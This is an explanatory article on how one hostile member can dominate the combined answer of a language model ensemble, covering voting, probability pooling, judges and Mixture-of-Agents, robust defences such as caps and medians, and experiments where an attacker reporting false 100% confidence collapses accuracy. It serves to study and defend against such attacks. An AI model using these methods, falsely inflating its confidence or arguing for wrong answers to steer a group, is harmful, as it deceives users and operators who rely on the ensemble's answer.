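# How one model can dominate the combined answer of several language models

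## How the outputs of several language models are combined

A language model ensemble gives the same question to several language models, called members, and combines their outputs into one answer. The aggregator is the rule or additional model that produces this answer. Many aggregators multiply each member's vote, score or probability by a number, called the member's weight, so that better members count for more. A member's influence is how much the final answer changes when that member's output changes. A member can have influence even if nobody has assigned it a weight. A hostile member produces outputs designed to make the combined answer wrong or to steer it to a chosen answer, and the harm it can do depends on how much influence it can gain through its own output.

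People combine language models because models differ, so one may answer correctly where another fails. In *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute these differences to factors including architecture, size, training data and training method. The practical benefit of combining models is less clear. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 67 models from 21 providers. A system that must return one of its members' answers cannot be right when every member is wrong. This was the case for 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among those models could have scored above 94.8%. Combining models rarely beat using the single best one. The gains came from combining models that fail on different questions, and adding more models does not guarantee such differences.

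Models also tend to fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, and more often when the models are accurate or related. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

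### Six ways of combining

Suppose three members receive the question "Which planet has the shortest day?" The correct answer is Jupiter, with Saturn close behind. Members A and B answer Jupiter and report 75% and 70% confidence. Member C answers Saturn and reports 95%. The aggregator has no information about whether C is hostile or mistaken.

**Plurality vote.** Each member's final answer has a weight of 1, whatever else the member writes, and the most frequent answer wins. In the example, Jupiter wins by two to one. For free text, where no two answers match word for word, some systems pick the response most similar to the others. A correct answer held by a minority always loses, which is the problem *The Majority is not always right* (2025) starts from. Most of the more complex rules try to recover such answers.

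**Voting weighted by stated confidence.** Here the input is each answer plus the probability of being right that the member reports for it. The aggregator adds up the confidence behind each answer, which gives Jupiter 1.45 and Saturn 0.95. An early and still familiar version comes from Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, where three chatbots discussed a question for up to three rounds and then voted. The winning answer is the one with the largest total

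Σ f(pᵢ), summed over the members i that gave that answer,

where pᵢ is the confidence that member i reports and f converts it into a weight. A report of exactly 1.0 earns a weight of 1.0. Reports from 0.9 up to 1.0 earn 0.8, those from 0.8 up to 0.9 earn 0.5, those between 0.6 and 0.8 earn 0.3, and anything lower earns 0.1. Chen and colleagues added this conversion because models report high confidence almost all the time, so the raw numbers barely separate a sure answer from a doubtful one. Now apply it to the planets. A and B get 0.3 each, C gets 0.8, and Saturn wins by 0.8 to 0.6. A correction for overconfidence has handed the decision to the most confident member. The benefit in ordinary use was modest: 79% accuracy against 76% for a plain majority on one set of commonsense questions, and 85% against 83% on school mathematics.

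Other versions differ mainly in where the number comes from. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the phrases "very confident", "moderately confident" and "uncertain" weights of 3, 2 and 1. *LENS* (Guo, 2025) uses a small trained predictor that reads the model's internal states, rather than the model's own report, to estimate how likely the model's answer is to be right. The system then adopts the answer with the highest estimate. This requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers often do not give.

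**Averaging next-token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An ensemble can average these distributions before anything appears on the page. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) gives the standard rule:

P(next token) = λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + … + λₙPₙ, with the λ's adding up to one.

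The λ's are the weights. Suppose models A, B and C each have a weight of one third. A puts 0.75 on "Jupiter" and 0.25 on "Saturn", and B puts 0.70 on "Jupiter" and 0.30 on "Saturn". If C puts 0.95 on "Saturn" and the rest on "Jupiter", the two answers tie at 0.5. If C instead puts 0.99 on "Saturn", "Saturn" leads by 0.513 to 0.487. C's weight is the same in both cases, so its extra influence comes entirely from how it spreads its probability.

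The method is difficult in practice because models split words into tokens differently, so the system must first align their vocabularies. *When to Ensemble* (2025) describes how one word's probability can be spread over several fragments. One of its two remedies replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which strongly penalises any token to which even one model gives a low probability.

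**Choice by a judge.** A judge is a language model that reads the full text of the candidate answers, including their reasoning, and scores them or picks one. Some systems train a separate scorer and choose the candidate with the highest score. Others show a general model all the candidates and ask it to pick the best. Another design in the survey by Chen and colleagues has language models score the responses as peer reviewers would and adds up the scores. These designs judge the text of each answer and don't need a weight for each member, so C wins if its case for Saturn reads better than the case for Jupiter.

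In **synthesis**, a model reads all the answers and writes a new one instead of picking one of them. The best-known design is Mixture-of-Agents (MoA), introduced in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It arranges models in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, answer the question independently. Each model in the second layer receives the question and all the first-layer answers, then writes an improved answer. The process repeats until a single model in the last layer writes the final text. Layer sizes are written in order, so 3-3-1 means three proposers, three models in the middle and one at the end. The original system used six open models in three layers. Under an automatic evaluator, and with a correction for length, its answers won 65.1% of comparisons with those of a fixed GPT-4 model, against 57.5% for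 GPT-4o, the strongest single model tested. The member models are long out of date, but *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) still uses both MoA and ReConcile as baselines.

MoA assigns no numerical weights to the proposers. It instructs the last model to evaluate their answers critically, since some may be "biased or incorrect", and lets that model decide how much to use each one. With the same model writing the final answer, Wang and colleagues found that the win rate ranged from 53.3% to 63.8% depending on which model supplied the proposals. The final text also shared more word sequences with the proposals that the evaluator rated higher. The last model was not simply copying the best proposal, because it did clearly worse when it had to select one instead of writing an answer. Each proposal therefore has something like a weight, but this weight depends on the text and changes with each question,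 so nobody can look it up beforehand or cap it.

**Reliability weights.** The last method weights each member by how often it has been right, usually using the log-odds of its accuracy, and ignores how sure it sounds. The aggregator adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If earlier tests gave A and B weights of 1.5 and 1.2 and gave C only 0.4, Jupiter wins by 2.7 to 0.4, and C's 95% confidence has no effect. Measuring accuracy takes many questions with known answers, which *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) names as the main limitation of the optimal rule.

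*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to weight models' votes without an answer key. The procedure estimates the right answers from the pattern of agreement, uses them to estimate each model's reliability, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. A model that does worse than random choice among the answers on offer gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it chose. With nine small models and 1,560 questions, the method reached 76.9% accuracy, two percentage points above the best single model and about as good as weights fitted on known answers.

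### Calibration

Weighting by stated confidence makes sense only if the reported numbers mean something. A member is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of the gap is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by reported confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences, counting each bin by its share of the answers:

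ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, a member model might answer 100 questions, with 90% confidence on 60 of them and 60% confidence on the other 40. If it gets 45 of the first group right (75%) and 24 of the second (60%), its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A member's confidence can have a low ECE without being useful for weighting its answers. A member that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% on every question has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this point in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* and found a similar pattern in three open models. The models reported confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their wrong answers clustered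 at the same high values as their right ones.

Stronger models are better calibrated, though unevenly. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), expected calibration error ranged from about 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy is wider on hard questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a frontier model 100 open conjectures in geometry. It estimated its chance of success at 62% on average and resolved about 10%.

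All of these figures describe models that are answering as well as they can. Calibration is measured on past answers, so a hostile member that scored well on a test can still report 100% confidence on the next question.

### The threat

From here on, the attacker controls only one member's output. It can choose that member's answer, reasoning, reported confidence and, where the system uses them, token probabilities. It cannot edit the user's question, the aggregator's instructions or the stored weights, and it can influence the other members only through text that the system passes to them.

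Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, describe how an attacker might come to control a member. The system may include a model from an untrusted third party, different organisations may run different members, or an intruder may break into the machine on which an honest member runs. They distinguish an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer, from a targeted one, which needs a particular wrong answer. Their attacker may control several colluding members, a stronger assumption than the single member considered here. Attackers also differ in whether they know the other members' answers, the rule for combining them, and the model that applies the rule. Assuming that the attacker knows all three gives an upper bound on the danger, but most real attackers are closer to seeing only their own member's output.

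A poisoned question, or a poisoned document attached to it, reaches every member at once, and extra members help little if the same text misleads them all. *SentinelAgent* (2025) lists crafted user prompts as one source of threats, alongside flawed system design and the models' own errors. A hostile member, by contrast, leaves the others intact, so the right answer is often still among the outputs and the aggregator has to avoid losing it.

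A weak model can also make the combined answer less accurate without anyone intending it. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) analyses a stronger and a weaker model that vote together. It separates "rescue" questions, which only the weaker model gets right, from "damage" questions, which only the stronger one gets right. The share of damage questions always exceeds the share of rescue questions by exactly the difference in the models' accuracy. If the models score 80% and 70%, and 8% of the questions are rescue questions, then 18% are damage questions. Adding the weaker model helps only if the vote gains more correct answers on the 8% than it loses on the 18%.

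Unlike the weak member, a hostile member can choose which questions it gets wrong. It can answer correctly nearly everywhere, keeping a respectable accuracy, and be wrong only on the questions that matter to the attacker. It can also support the wrong answer that honest models are already prone to give, and the results on the Colombian law questions suggest that other models would often agree with it.

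### Three routes to excess influence

A hostile member can raise its own weight, lower the weights of the others, or change what the others answer, depending on how the outputs are combined. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) notes that existing MoA systems assume every member cooperates, and presents two kinds of deceptive member that show the difference between the first two methods. A "promoter" argues for a wrong answer. An "opposer" also argues against the right one, so that the model reading the answers gives less weight to what honest members wrote.

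| Way of combining | Raise its own weight | Lower the others' weights | Change the others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | No, every vote counts 1 | No | Only if members read one another before voting |
| Stated confidence | Report a higher number | Sow doubt during discussion, so that the others report less | Only if members read one another before voting |
| Next-token averaging | Put nearly all probability on one token | Not while the weights are fixed | Yes, every member continues from the winning token |
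| Judge | Write text that scores higher | Argue against the right answer, if the judge reads the candidates together | No |
| Synthesis (MoA) | Write text that the last model relies on | Argue against the right answer | Yes, if there is a layer in between |
| Reliability weights | Build a good record first | Possible in principle where weights come from agreement | Only if members read one another before voting |

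A single output can affect the combined answer in more than one way. ReConcile weights each member's vote by its reported confidence, and also includes that confidence and the member's answer in the other members' prompts for the next round of discussion. A hostile member that falsely reports 100% confidence can therefore increase the weight of its own vote and help persuade an honest member to abandon a correct answer. To separate these two effects, an experiment needs to record a vote taken before the members read one another's outputs, as well as the final accuracy.

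## What the mathematics of weighting allows one member to do

This time, the planet question goes to a group whose third member, C, is hostile. A and B correctly answer Jupiter, and each reports 70% confidence. C answers Saturn and reports 99%. Jupiter and Saturn are the only options, so A and B each give Saturn the other 30%.

### One attack, five rules

Jupiter wins a plurality vote by two to one, and C's 99% confidence has no effect. Jupiter also wins by 1.40 to 0.99 if the aggregator adds up the confidence behind each answer.

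Averaging the probabilities from the same reports gives the opposite result. Jupiter's average is (0.70 + 0.70 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.47, so Saturn wins with 0.53. This happens because averaging also counts the 30% that A and B each gave Saturn, while C gave Jupiter only 1%.

The log-odds rule converts each confidence p into the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 for a report of 70% and 4.60 for a report of 99%. Jupiter's two votes add up to 1.69, so Saturn wins easily with 4.60. The last rule adopts the most confident member's answer, which is again Saturn.

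The table shows how many honest members it takes to defeat C if they all back Jupiter at 70%. With a cap, the aggregator treats any report above 90% as 90%.

| Rule | Jupiter against Saturn, with two honest members | Honest members needed if C reports 99% | If C reports 99.99% | If reports are capped at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 2 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Summed confidence | 1.40 to 0.99 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
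| Averaged probability | 0.47 to 0.53 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Summed log-odds | 1.69 to 4.60 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| Most confident answer | 0.70 to 0.99 | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |

When the models' answers are combined as log-odds, C can outweigh any number of honest members by reporting a probability with enough nines, such as 99.99%. Averaging the probabilities limits C's influence, so three honest members are enough to outweigh it even if it reports 100%.

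Summed confidence picks the right answer here partly because the question has only two options. An honest member never reports less than 50% for the answer it prefers, so C's report counts for at most twice as much as an honest one. On a question with many options, two honest members might each give the right answer 40%, and their total of 0.80 would lose to C's 0.99. Averaging, by contrast, does better with more options. If there are four and A and B spread their remaining 30% evenly over the three wrong ones, Jupiter still averages 0.47 but Saturn drops to 0.40.

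### The best rule for honest voters

Log-odds weighting is the best possible rule when the numbers it uses are true, even though it looks like a poor choice in this example. Nitzan and Paroush proved this in 1982 for voters choosing between two answers, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof.

Assume that member i is right with probability pᵢ, that the members err independently, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If Jupiter is correct, the probability of the votes that came in is the product of pᵢ for every member that voted Jupiter and 1 − pᵢ for every member that voted Saturn. If Saturn is correct, pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ change places. Dividing one probability by the other gives

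P(votes if Jupiter) ÷ P(votes if Saturn) = [product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over Jupiter's voters] ÷ [product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over Saturn's voters].

Jupiter is the more likely answer when this ratio is above one. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so Jupiter is more likely exactly when the log-odds of its voters add up to more than those of Saturn's voters. The rule therefore picks the more likely answer for every pattern of votes, and no other rule that uses only the votes and the accuracies can be right more often.

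Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, give an example in which it is clearly sensible for one member to outvote the others. Three students judge whether a suspect is guilty. One says "not guilty" with 76% confidence, and the other two say "guilty" with 51% confidence each. The first student's vote gets a weight of 1.15 and the other two get 0.04 each, so the group acquits with a combined confidence of 75%. A simple majority would have convicted the suspect on two votes that were close to guesses and carried almost no evidence.

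Weighting can greatly improve accuracy. Suppose C is honest and is right 99% of the time, while A and B are each right 70% of the time. The log-odds rule follows C on every question and scores 99%, while plurality scores 90.6%. Now suppose C is hostile, reports the same 99% accuracy and is wrong every time. The log-odds rule still follows C and scores zero. Plurality is right only when A and B are both right, which happens on 49% of questions, slightly worse than tossing a coin. With these numbers, plurality is the better choice if the chance that C is hostile is above about 15%.

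*Towards Group Learning* (2022) states that the log-odds rule is optimal when the competences used are the true ones. A member's stated confidence is only a claim about its own competence, and the formula does not test that claim. Using scoring rules to reward members for accurate reports does not help against a member whose goal is a wrong answer. Near a selection cutoff, this approach can fail even with members whose only goal is to be selected.

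C can outweigh the other members at an accuracy below 99%. *Beyond Majority Voting* extends the log-odds rule to any number of options and gives the accuracy above which one member outweighs all the others together and so decides the combined answer alone. Against two members at 70% on a two-answer question, the threshold is 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%. With four options it rises to 94.2%, because honest members are less likely to agree by accident when there are more wrong answers. Rescaling the weights does not prevent this dominance. *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* maps every set of optimal weights for three voters. When one voter's log-odds exceed the other two's combined, every such set gives that voter more than half of the total weight.

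At 100% confidence the log-odds are infinite, so an aggregator needs a special convention. Meyen and colleagues' convention makes the whole group certain if one member is certain. If two certain members disagree, it discards their votes and the third member decides. Under this convention, a hostile member that claims certainty could overrule any number of honest members that report at most 99.9%. Berend and Kontorovich point out that the same problem arises with measured accuracy. A member that gets all five of its test questions right has a measured accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight.

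### Averaging and multiplying probabilities

Some aggregators receive a probability for every possible answer instead of a vote and a confidence. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of these probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them:

P(answer) = c × P₁(answer)^w₁ × P₂(answer)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(answer)^wₙ,

where the weights w add up to one and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. On a two-answer question this is the same as averaging the members' log-odds. With equal weights it picks the same winner as adding them up, but with less confidence: Jupiter gets 28% in the example, against 5% if the aggregator treats the summed log-odds as a probability.

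*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) uses both methods to combine forecasts from language models, with coefficients learned from past forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better on real data, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities. Suppose one expert gives an outcome 0.1% and another gives it 50%. The linear pool puts it at about 25%, and the logarithmic pool at about 3%. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, argue that 3% is more sensible if both experts are calibrated, since a calibrated expert needs strong evidence to go as low as 0.1%, while a report of 50% is no evidence either way. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, also says that the case for averaging log-odds as the standard method assumes that judgments are calibrated and independent.

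A hostile member can report 0.1% with no evidence. If it reports exactly zero, the product is zero whatever the others report. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and counts its absence as a disadvantage of the linear pool, because a member of a linear pool cannot block an outcome it finds unacceptable. But a hostile member can use the veto to remove the right answer. A near-zero probability is almost as effective. If twelve honest members each give Jupiter 90% and a hostile one gives it one in a trillion, the combined answer with equal weights is still Saturn.

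Linear and logarithmic pooling differ in how much a small change in one report moves the combined answer. In a linear pool of three equal members, each percentage point that C moves from Jupiter to Saturn shifts the average by a third of a point, wherever C starts, so C can never shift it by more than about 33 points in total. With log-odds, raising a report from 70% to 71% adds 0.05 to the member's weight, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, almost as much as the entire vote of an honest member at 70%. The weight grows without limit as the report approaches 100%, so logarithmic pooling does not bound a member's influence.

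The limit on one member's influence depends on whether the inputs themselves are limited. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) considers a model trained on many machines, each of which proposes an update. It proves that if the system combines the proposals by any weighted sum, one hostile machine can produce any result it likes. The machine works out what the others contribute, subtracts that from the result it wants, and divides by its own weight. This works because an update can be arbitrarily large. Probabilities must lie between zero and one, which limits how far one member can move the linear pool. Log-odds have no such limit, so the proof applies directly to the logarithmic pool. If C knows the reports of A and B, it can make the logarithmic pool give Saturn exactly 90% by reporting 99.975%.

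Neyman and Roughgarden found that this also defeats attempts to learn the weights over time. They score a forecast by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the aggregator will answer T questions and starts by giving one expert at least half the weight. On the first question, that expert reports a probability of e^(−T) for the outcome that then occurs. The pool's loss is at least about T/2, equivalent to an extra half unit on every question. If the other expert is perfect from then on, the aggregator can never catch up with it. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore had to assume calibrated experts to prove that weights can be learned at all. They could relax this assumption slightly to allow experts whose probabilities are too low by up to a fixed factor, but a hostile member can exceed that factor with one report.

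Linear pooling offers less protection when members write text together one token at a time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, with fixed weights, altering the input shifts an averaged ensemble by no more than the weighted average of the shifts in its members. This result compares all the models along the same sequence of tokens, so it bounds the effect on a single step but not on the whole answer. During generation, every member continues from the chosen token, so a hostile member that changes the outcome of one close choice early on also changes what the honest members write next.

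### Capping confidence

An aggregator can keep log-odds and still limit each member's weight by treating any report above a cap as if it were at the cap. With a cap of 90%, the largest possible weight is ln 9, or 2.20. Three honest members at 70% add up to 2.54, enough to outweigh C, where six were needed before. Two honest members add up to only 1.69, which would be enough only if the cap were below 84.5%.

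Probability also justifies a cap. Suppose the designer thinks a member has a one-in-ten chance of being hostile and always wrong. If that member reports 99% confidence, its answer has a 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 probability of being right, and even a report of 100% justifies no more than 0.90. If hostile members report very high confidence more often than honest ones do, the right cap is lower still.

A cap also reduces the influence of honest experts. Suppose three members are right 70% of the time and a fourth is right 99% of the time. Without a cap, the log-odds rule follows the expert and scores 99%. With a cap of 90%, the other three can outvote the expert when they all agree, and accuracy falls to 96.7%. If the fourth member is instead hostile and always wrong, the cap raises accuracy from zero to 34.3%, the share of questions on which all three honest members are right. The cap therefore lowers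 accuracy by about two percentage points with the expert and raises it by 34 with the hostile member, but a system that is right only about a third of the time is still not safe.

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, cap the weight of each vote in a panel of three language models that debate a question. Their aggregator uses log-odds weights based on each model's past reliability. It keeps the reliability figure between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single vote on a two-answer question can never weigh more than 2.94. It does not use the models' stated confidence. When they shuffled the confidence reports across 4,500 recorded debates, no result changed.

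Coarse confidence scales limit weights in a similar way. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* compared two scales by drawing 16 answers per question from one small model, GPT-4.1-nano, on eight classification tasks. Weighting answers 3, 2 or 1 for three levels of confidence did better than a plain vote, and weighting them by a score from 0 to 10 did best. But every answer came from an honest model. A hostile member on the three-level scale counts for at most three times as much as the least confident honest one, but on the 0-to-10 scale, one member that reports 10 outweighs nine that each report 1.

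Averaging probabilities on a two-answer question also caps each member's influence, because it picks the same winner as a vote in which each member's weight is p − ½, which can never exceed one half. In the example, C's weight is 0.49, against 0.20 each for A and B. Berend and Kontorovich analyse this rule as an alternative to log-odds weights when there is too little data to measure accuracy well. For members close to 50%, the two rules nearly agree, up to a constant factor. Berend and Kontorovich note that the p − ½ rule cannot exploit a single highly competent expert as the optimal log-odds rule does. For the same reason, it gives less weight to a member that only appears highly competent.

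### Medians and trimmed means

A cap keeps the extreme report in the calculation but makes it less extreme. Statisticians have other methods that reduce the effect of extreme values or drop them. The simplest is the median, the middle value when the reports are put in order. The three probabilities for Jupiter are 0.01, 0.70 and 0.70, so the median is 0.70 and Jupiter wins. The median would still be 0.70 if C reported one in a trillion.

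C can still influence the median, especially when the honest members disagree. As long as hostile members are a minority, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest values, but C can choose which end it moves towards. If A gives Jupiter 70% and B gives it only 40%, C can bring the median down to 40%, and Saturn wins.

The usual way to compare methods of combining reports is by their breakdown point, the share of false reports needed to push the result arbitrarily far from the honest values. Probabilities are bounded, so for them the useful test is whether false reports can push the result outside the honest range. The ordinary mean has a breakdown point of zero because a single false report can move it that far. The median has a breakdown point of one half. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, has a breakdown point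 equal to the share of reports dropped at each end.

Guo and Kong's *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) proves that trimming is the best possible method under certain conditions. In their model, n experts each report "yes" or "no", the honest ones are equally accurate, and up to k are hostile. The hostile experts know the truth and everyone else's report, and can work together. The aggregator doesn't know how the honest experts' errors are correlated, so Guo and Kong look for the rule that does best in the worst case. When loss is the absolute distance between the output and the truth, that rule drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest. The worst-case loss depends on the share of hostile experts, not on their number.

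The proof holds only if the share of hostile experts is small enough. For experts who are right 70% of the time on evenly balanced questions, the limit under the formula is two hostile experts in seven. The planet example has one in three, which is over the limit. Above the limit, the rule with the best guarantee is to ignore all the reports and give a fixed answer. This fits the earlier calculation, in which plurality was right only 49% of the time with one hostile member and two who were each right 70% of the time. Adding one more honest member lowers the hostile share to a quarter, which is within the limit.

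The designer also has to guess k. Guo and Kong show that the worst-case loss grows roughly in proportion to the error in that guess. Guessing too low leaves hostile reports in, and guessing too high throws out honest ones. They also tested a related robust rule on 100 image classifiers, adding hostile ones that always opposed the honest majority. A simple majority vote did nearly as well as the robust rule, because most of the classifiers were right most of the time. Averaging did well against a few hostile members but got worse quickly as their number grew. When the hostile members answered at random instead, averaging did better than the robust rule as long as there were few of them.

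When each report is a list of numbers, such as scores on several criteria, an aggregator can use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a tug-of-war in which every voter pulls the result towards its own report with the same force, however far away that report is. A minority of voters cannot move the result arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is again one half. With one number per voter, the ordinary median gives no voter a reason to misreport, at least when the number of voters is odd. With two or more numbers, a voter can gain by misreporting. The paper gives a simple case in which this brings the result about 13% closer to the voter's target, and proves that in rare arrangements the gain has no upper limit.

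*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) applies the geometric median to language models. In its system, DecentLLMs, some models write answers and others score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and logical consistency. The geometric median combines the scores for each answer, and the answer with the best combined score wins. A hostile scorer that gives full marks to a bad answer therefore has limited effect. The method does not protect against a hostile writer whose answer misleads the honest scorers, because the median will be high if most of them give that answer high marks.

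All of these methods have a limitation that better statistics cannot remove. In the earlier example, the three reports could still be 70%, 70% and 99% if the right answer were Saturn, A and B shared a misconception, and C were an honest member with the relevant information. The median would then reject the only correct member, while the log-odds rule would give the right answer. No rule that uses only those three reports can be right in both situations, because a hostile member can submit the same report as an honest member that has decisive information. Guo and Kong generalize this conclusion to more varied experts and reports, where the damage that k hostile experts can do depends on how much k experts could change an ideal aggregator's judgment.

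### Aggregators that read text

All the results so far concern aggregators that combine answers with a formula. A judge or the last model in a Mixture-of-Agents system has no such formula, so there is no number to cap and no known breakdown point.

Some evidence suggests that such models are more easily swayed by an extreme opinion than a simple average is. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) had several language models research and forecast the same event, then asked another model to read all the forecasts, weigh their merits and give a final probability. The result was substantially less accurate than the plain average. The final model's written reasoning showed that it tended to overemphasize outlying opinions, even though none of the forecasters was hostile. Alur and colleagues got better results by having the final model look for disagreements and run new searches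 to settle them, which gave it evidence from outside the forecasts.

Stan and Napoletano avoid the problem by discarding the text of the arguments. Their aggregator records only which model proposed, challenged or conceded which answer. The answers are then combined by a formula again, which makes it possible to cap one member's influence, but any good reasons that an honest minority gave are lost. One model can still sway the others during the debate, because they read one another's arguments before the aggregator counts anything. Models of opinion dynamics, which describe how members move towards one another's views over several rounds, can express this influence as a number, but estimating that number requires observing real language models in debate.

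## Experiments with false confidence reports

CP-WBFT (confidence-probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance) combines the answers of several language models, giving more weight to those with the highest confidence. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* to keep the group accurate even when most of its members are unreliable. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may fail or lie in any way. A second team later tested the method with a member that reported false confidence, and accuracy collapsed on some sets of questions.

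### CP-WBFT without false reports

The members form a network, and each one reads the answers of the members it is linked to. In the best-connected network, the complete graph, each member reads the answers of all the others.

CP-WBFT obtains a member's confidence in one of two ways. The prompt-level probe instructs the member to write a number between 0 and 1 next to its answer, and explains what each fifth of the scale means. The hidden-state probe takes the model's internal values as it writes, averages them over the words of the answer, compresses the resulting 4,096 numbers to 256, and passes these to a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. On test questions, the classifiers for two 8-billion-parameter Llama models were right about 85% of the time for school mathematics and 93% to 95% of the time for requests that sound dangerous but are often harmless.

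Each member first adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. The aggregator then groups the members by answer, averages the confidence within each group, and picks the answer with the highest average. The number of members in a group matters only if two averages tie.

The second step compares the average confidence behind each answer, so an extra supporter can make an answer lose. Suppose A answers Jupiter with 90% confidence, B answers Jupiter with 70%, and C answers Saturn with 85%. Jupiter's average is 80%, so Saturn wins, although Jupiter would have won without B. If C reports 100%, its answer beats one given by any number of honest members at 99%. C also wins the first step, which favours its answer over that of any neighbour reporting less than 100%. CP-WBFT is therefore as vulnerable to false confidence reports as the rule that follows the most confident member.

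Zheng and colleagues tested networks of seven members, six of which they labelled Byzantine. With the hidden-state probe and a complete graph, the members' average accuracy rose from 14.3% to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. The prompt-level probe raised accuracy from 70% to 90% on mathematics, but only from 25.7% to 30% on the safety questions. In a star-shaped network with a Byzantine member at the centre, accuracy on the safety questions fell from 17.1% to 4.3%.

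Zheng and colleagues tested ten questions per task, which they picked because a stronger model tended to get them right and a weaker one tended to get them wrong. The Byzantine members were the weaker models, answering as well as they could and reporting their confidence honestly. An accuracy of 14.3% is one in seven, so in the hidden-state tests the stronger model was right and the six weaker ones were wrong. To reach 100%, the probe only had to give the stronger model's right answers more confidence than the weaker model's wrong ones. In the mathematics test with the prompt-level probe, the starting accuracy of 70% means the six Byzantine members were right about two thirds of the time.

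The hidden-state result still shows why confidence weighting is attractive. The method found the right answer to all ten questions even though one member was right and six were wrong, while a plurality vote would have failed on all of them.

### One member that always reports 1.0

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested CP-WBFT with a dishonest member. Their standard system had four strong models, two weaker models that answered honestly, and one attacker. For each question, the attacker sent an answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question and reported a confidence of 1.0. The first test used 100 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with GPT-4o-mini for the strong models and GPT-3.5-turbo for the weak ones. The second used 30 commonsense questions, with GPT-5 for the strong models and GPT-4o for the weak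 ones.

In the complete graph, average accuracy fell from 52.7% to 42.3% on MATH and from 69.0% to 14.3% on the commonsense questions. These averages include the attacker, which is almost never right, so they can't exceed about 86%. The damage is clearer in the strong members, whose accuracy fell from 81% to 50% on MATH and from 85% to 17% on the commonsense questions. The attacker caused these drops without making a persuasive argument or answering the right question.

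The honest members ended up right on five of the 30 questions. With so few questions, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 7% to 34%, but even 34% is far below the strong members' starting accuracy of 85%.

The two weak members are a more serious complication, because a weak model that is wrong and overconfident can mislead the strong ones without any false report. Lee and colleagues did not run the same seven members with an attacker that reported its actual confidence, so the fall on MATH combines the effects of the false report and ordinary overconfidence. But the weak members' accuracy on MATH rose from 23% to 49%, because the method pulled all the members towards the same answers.

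Two further experiments help separate these effects. In one, Lee and colleagues replaced the weak members with more attackers on 30 MATH problems. Final average accuracy was 31.4% with one attacker, 30.5% with two and 34.3% with three, so one false report did about as much damage as three. In the other, four copies of GPT-5.6-sol faced three attackers, with no weak members, on problems from HMMT, a mathematics tournament. The four strong members' accuracy fell from 100% to 10%, which only the attackers could have caused.

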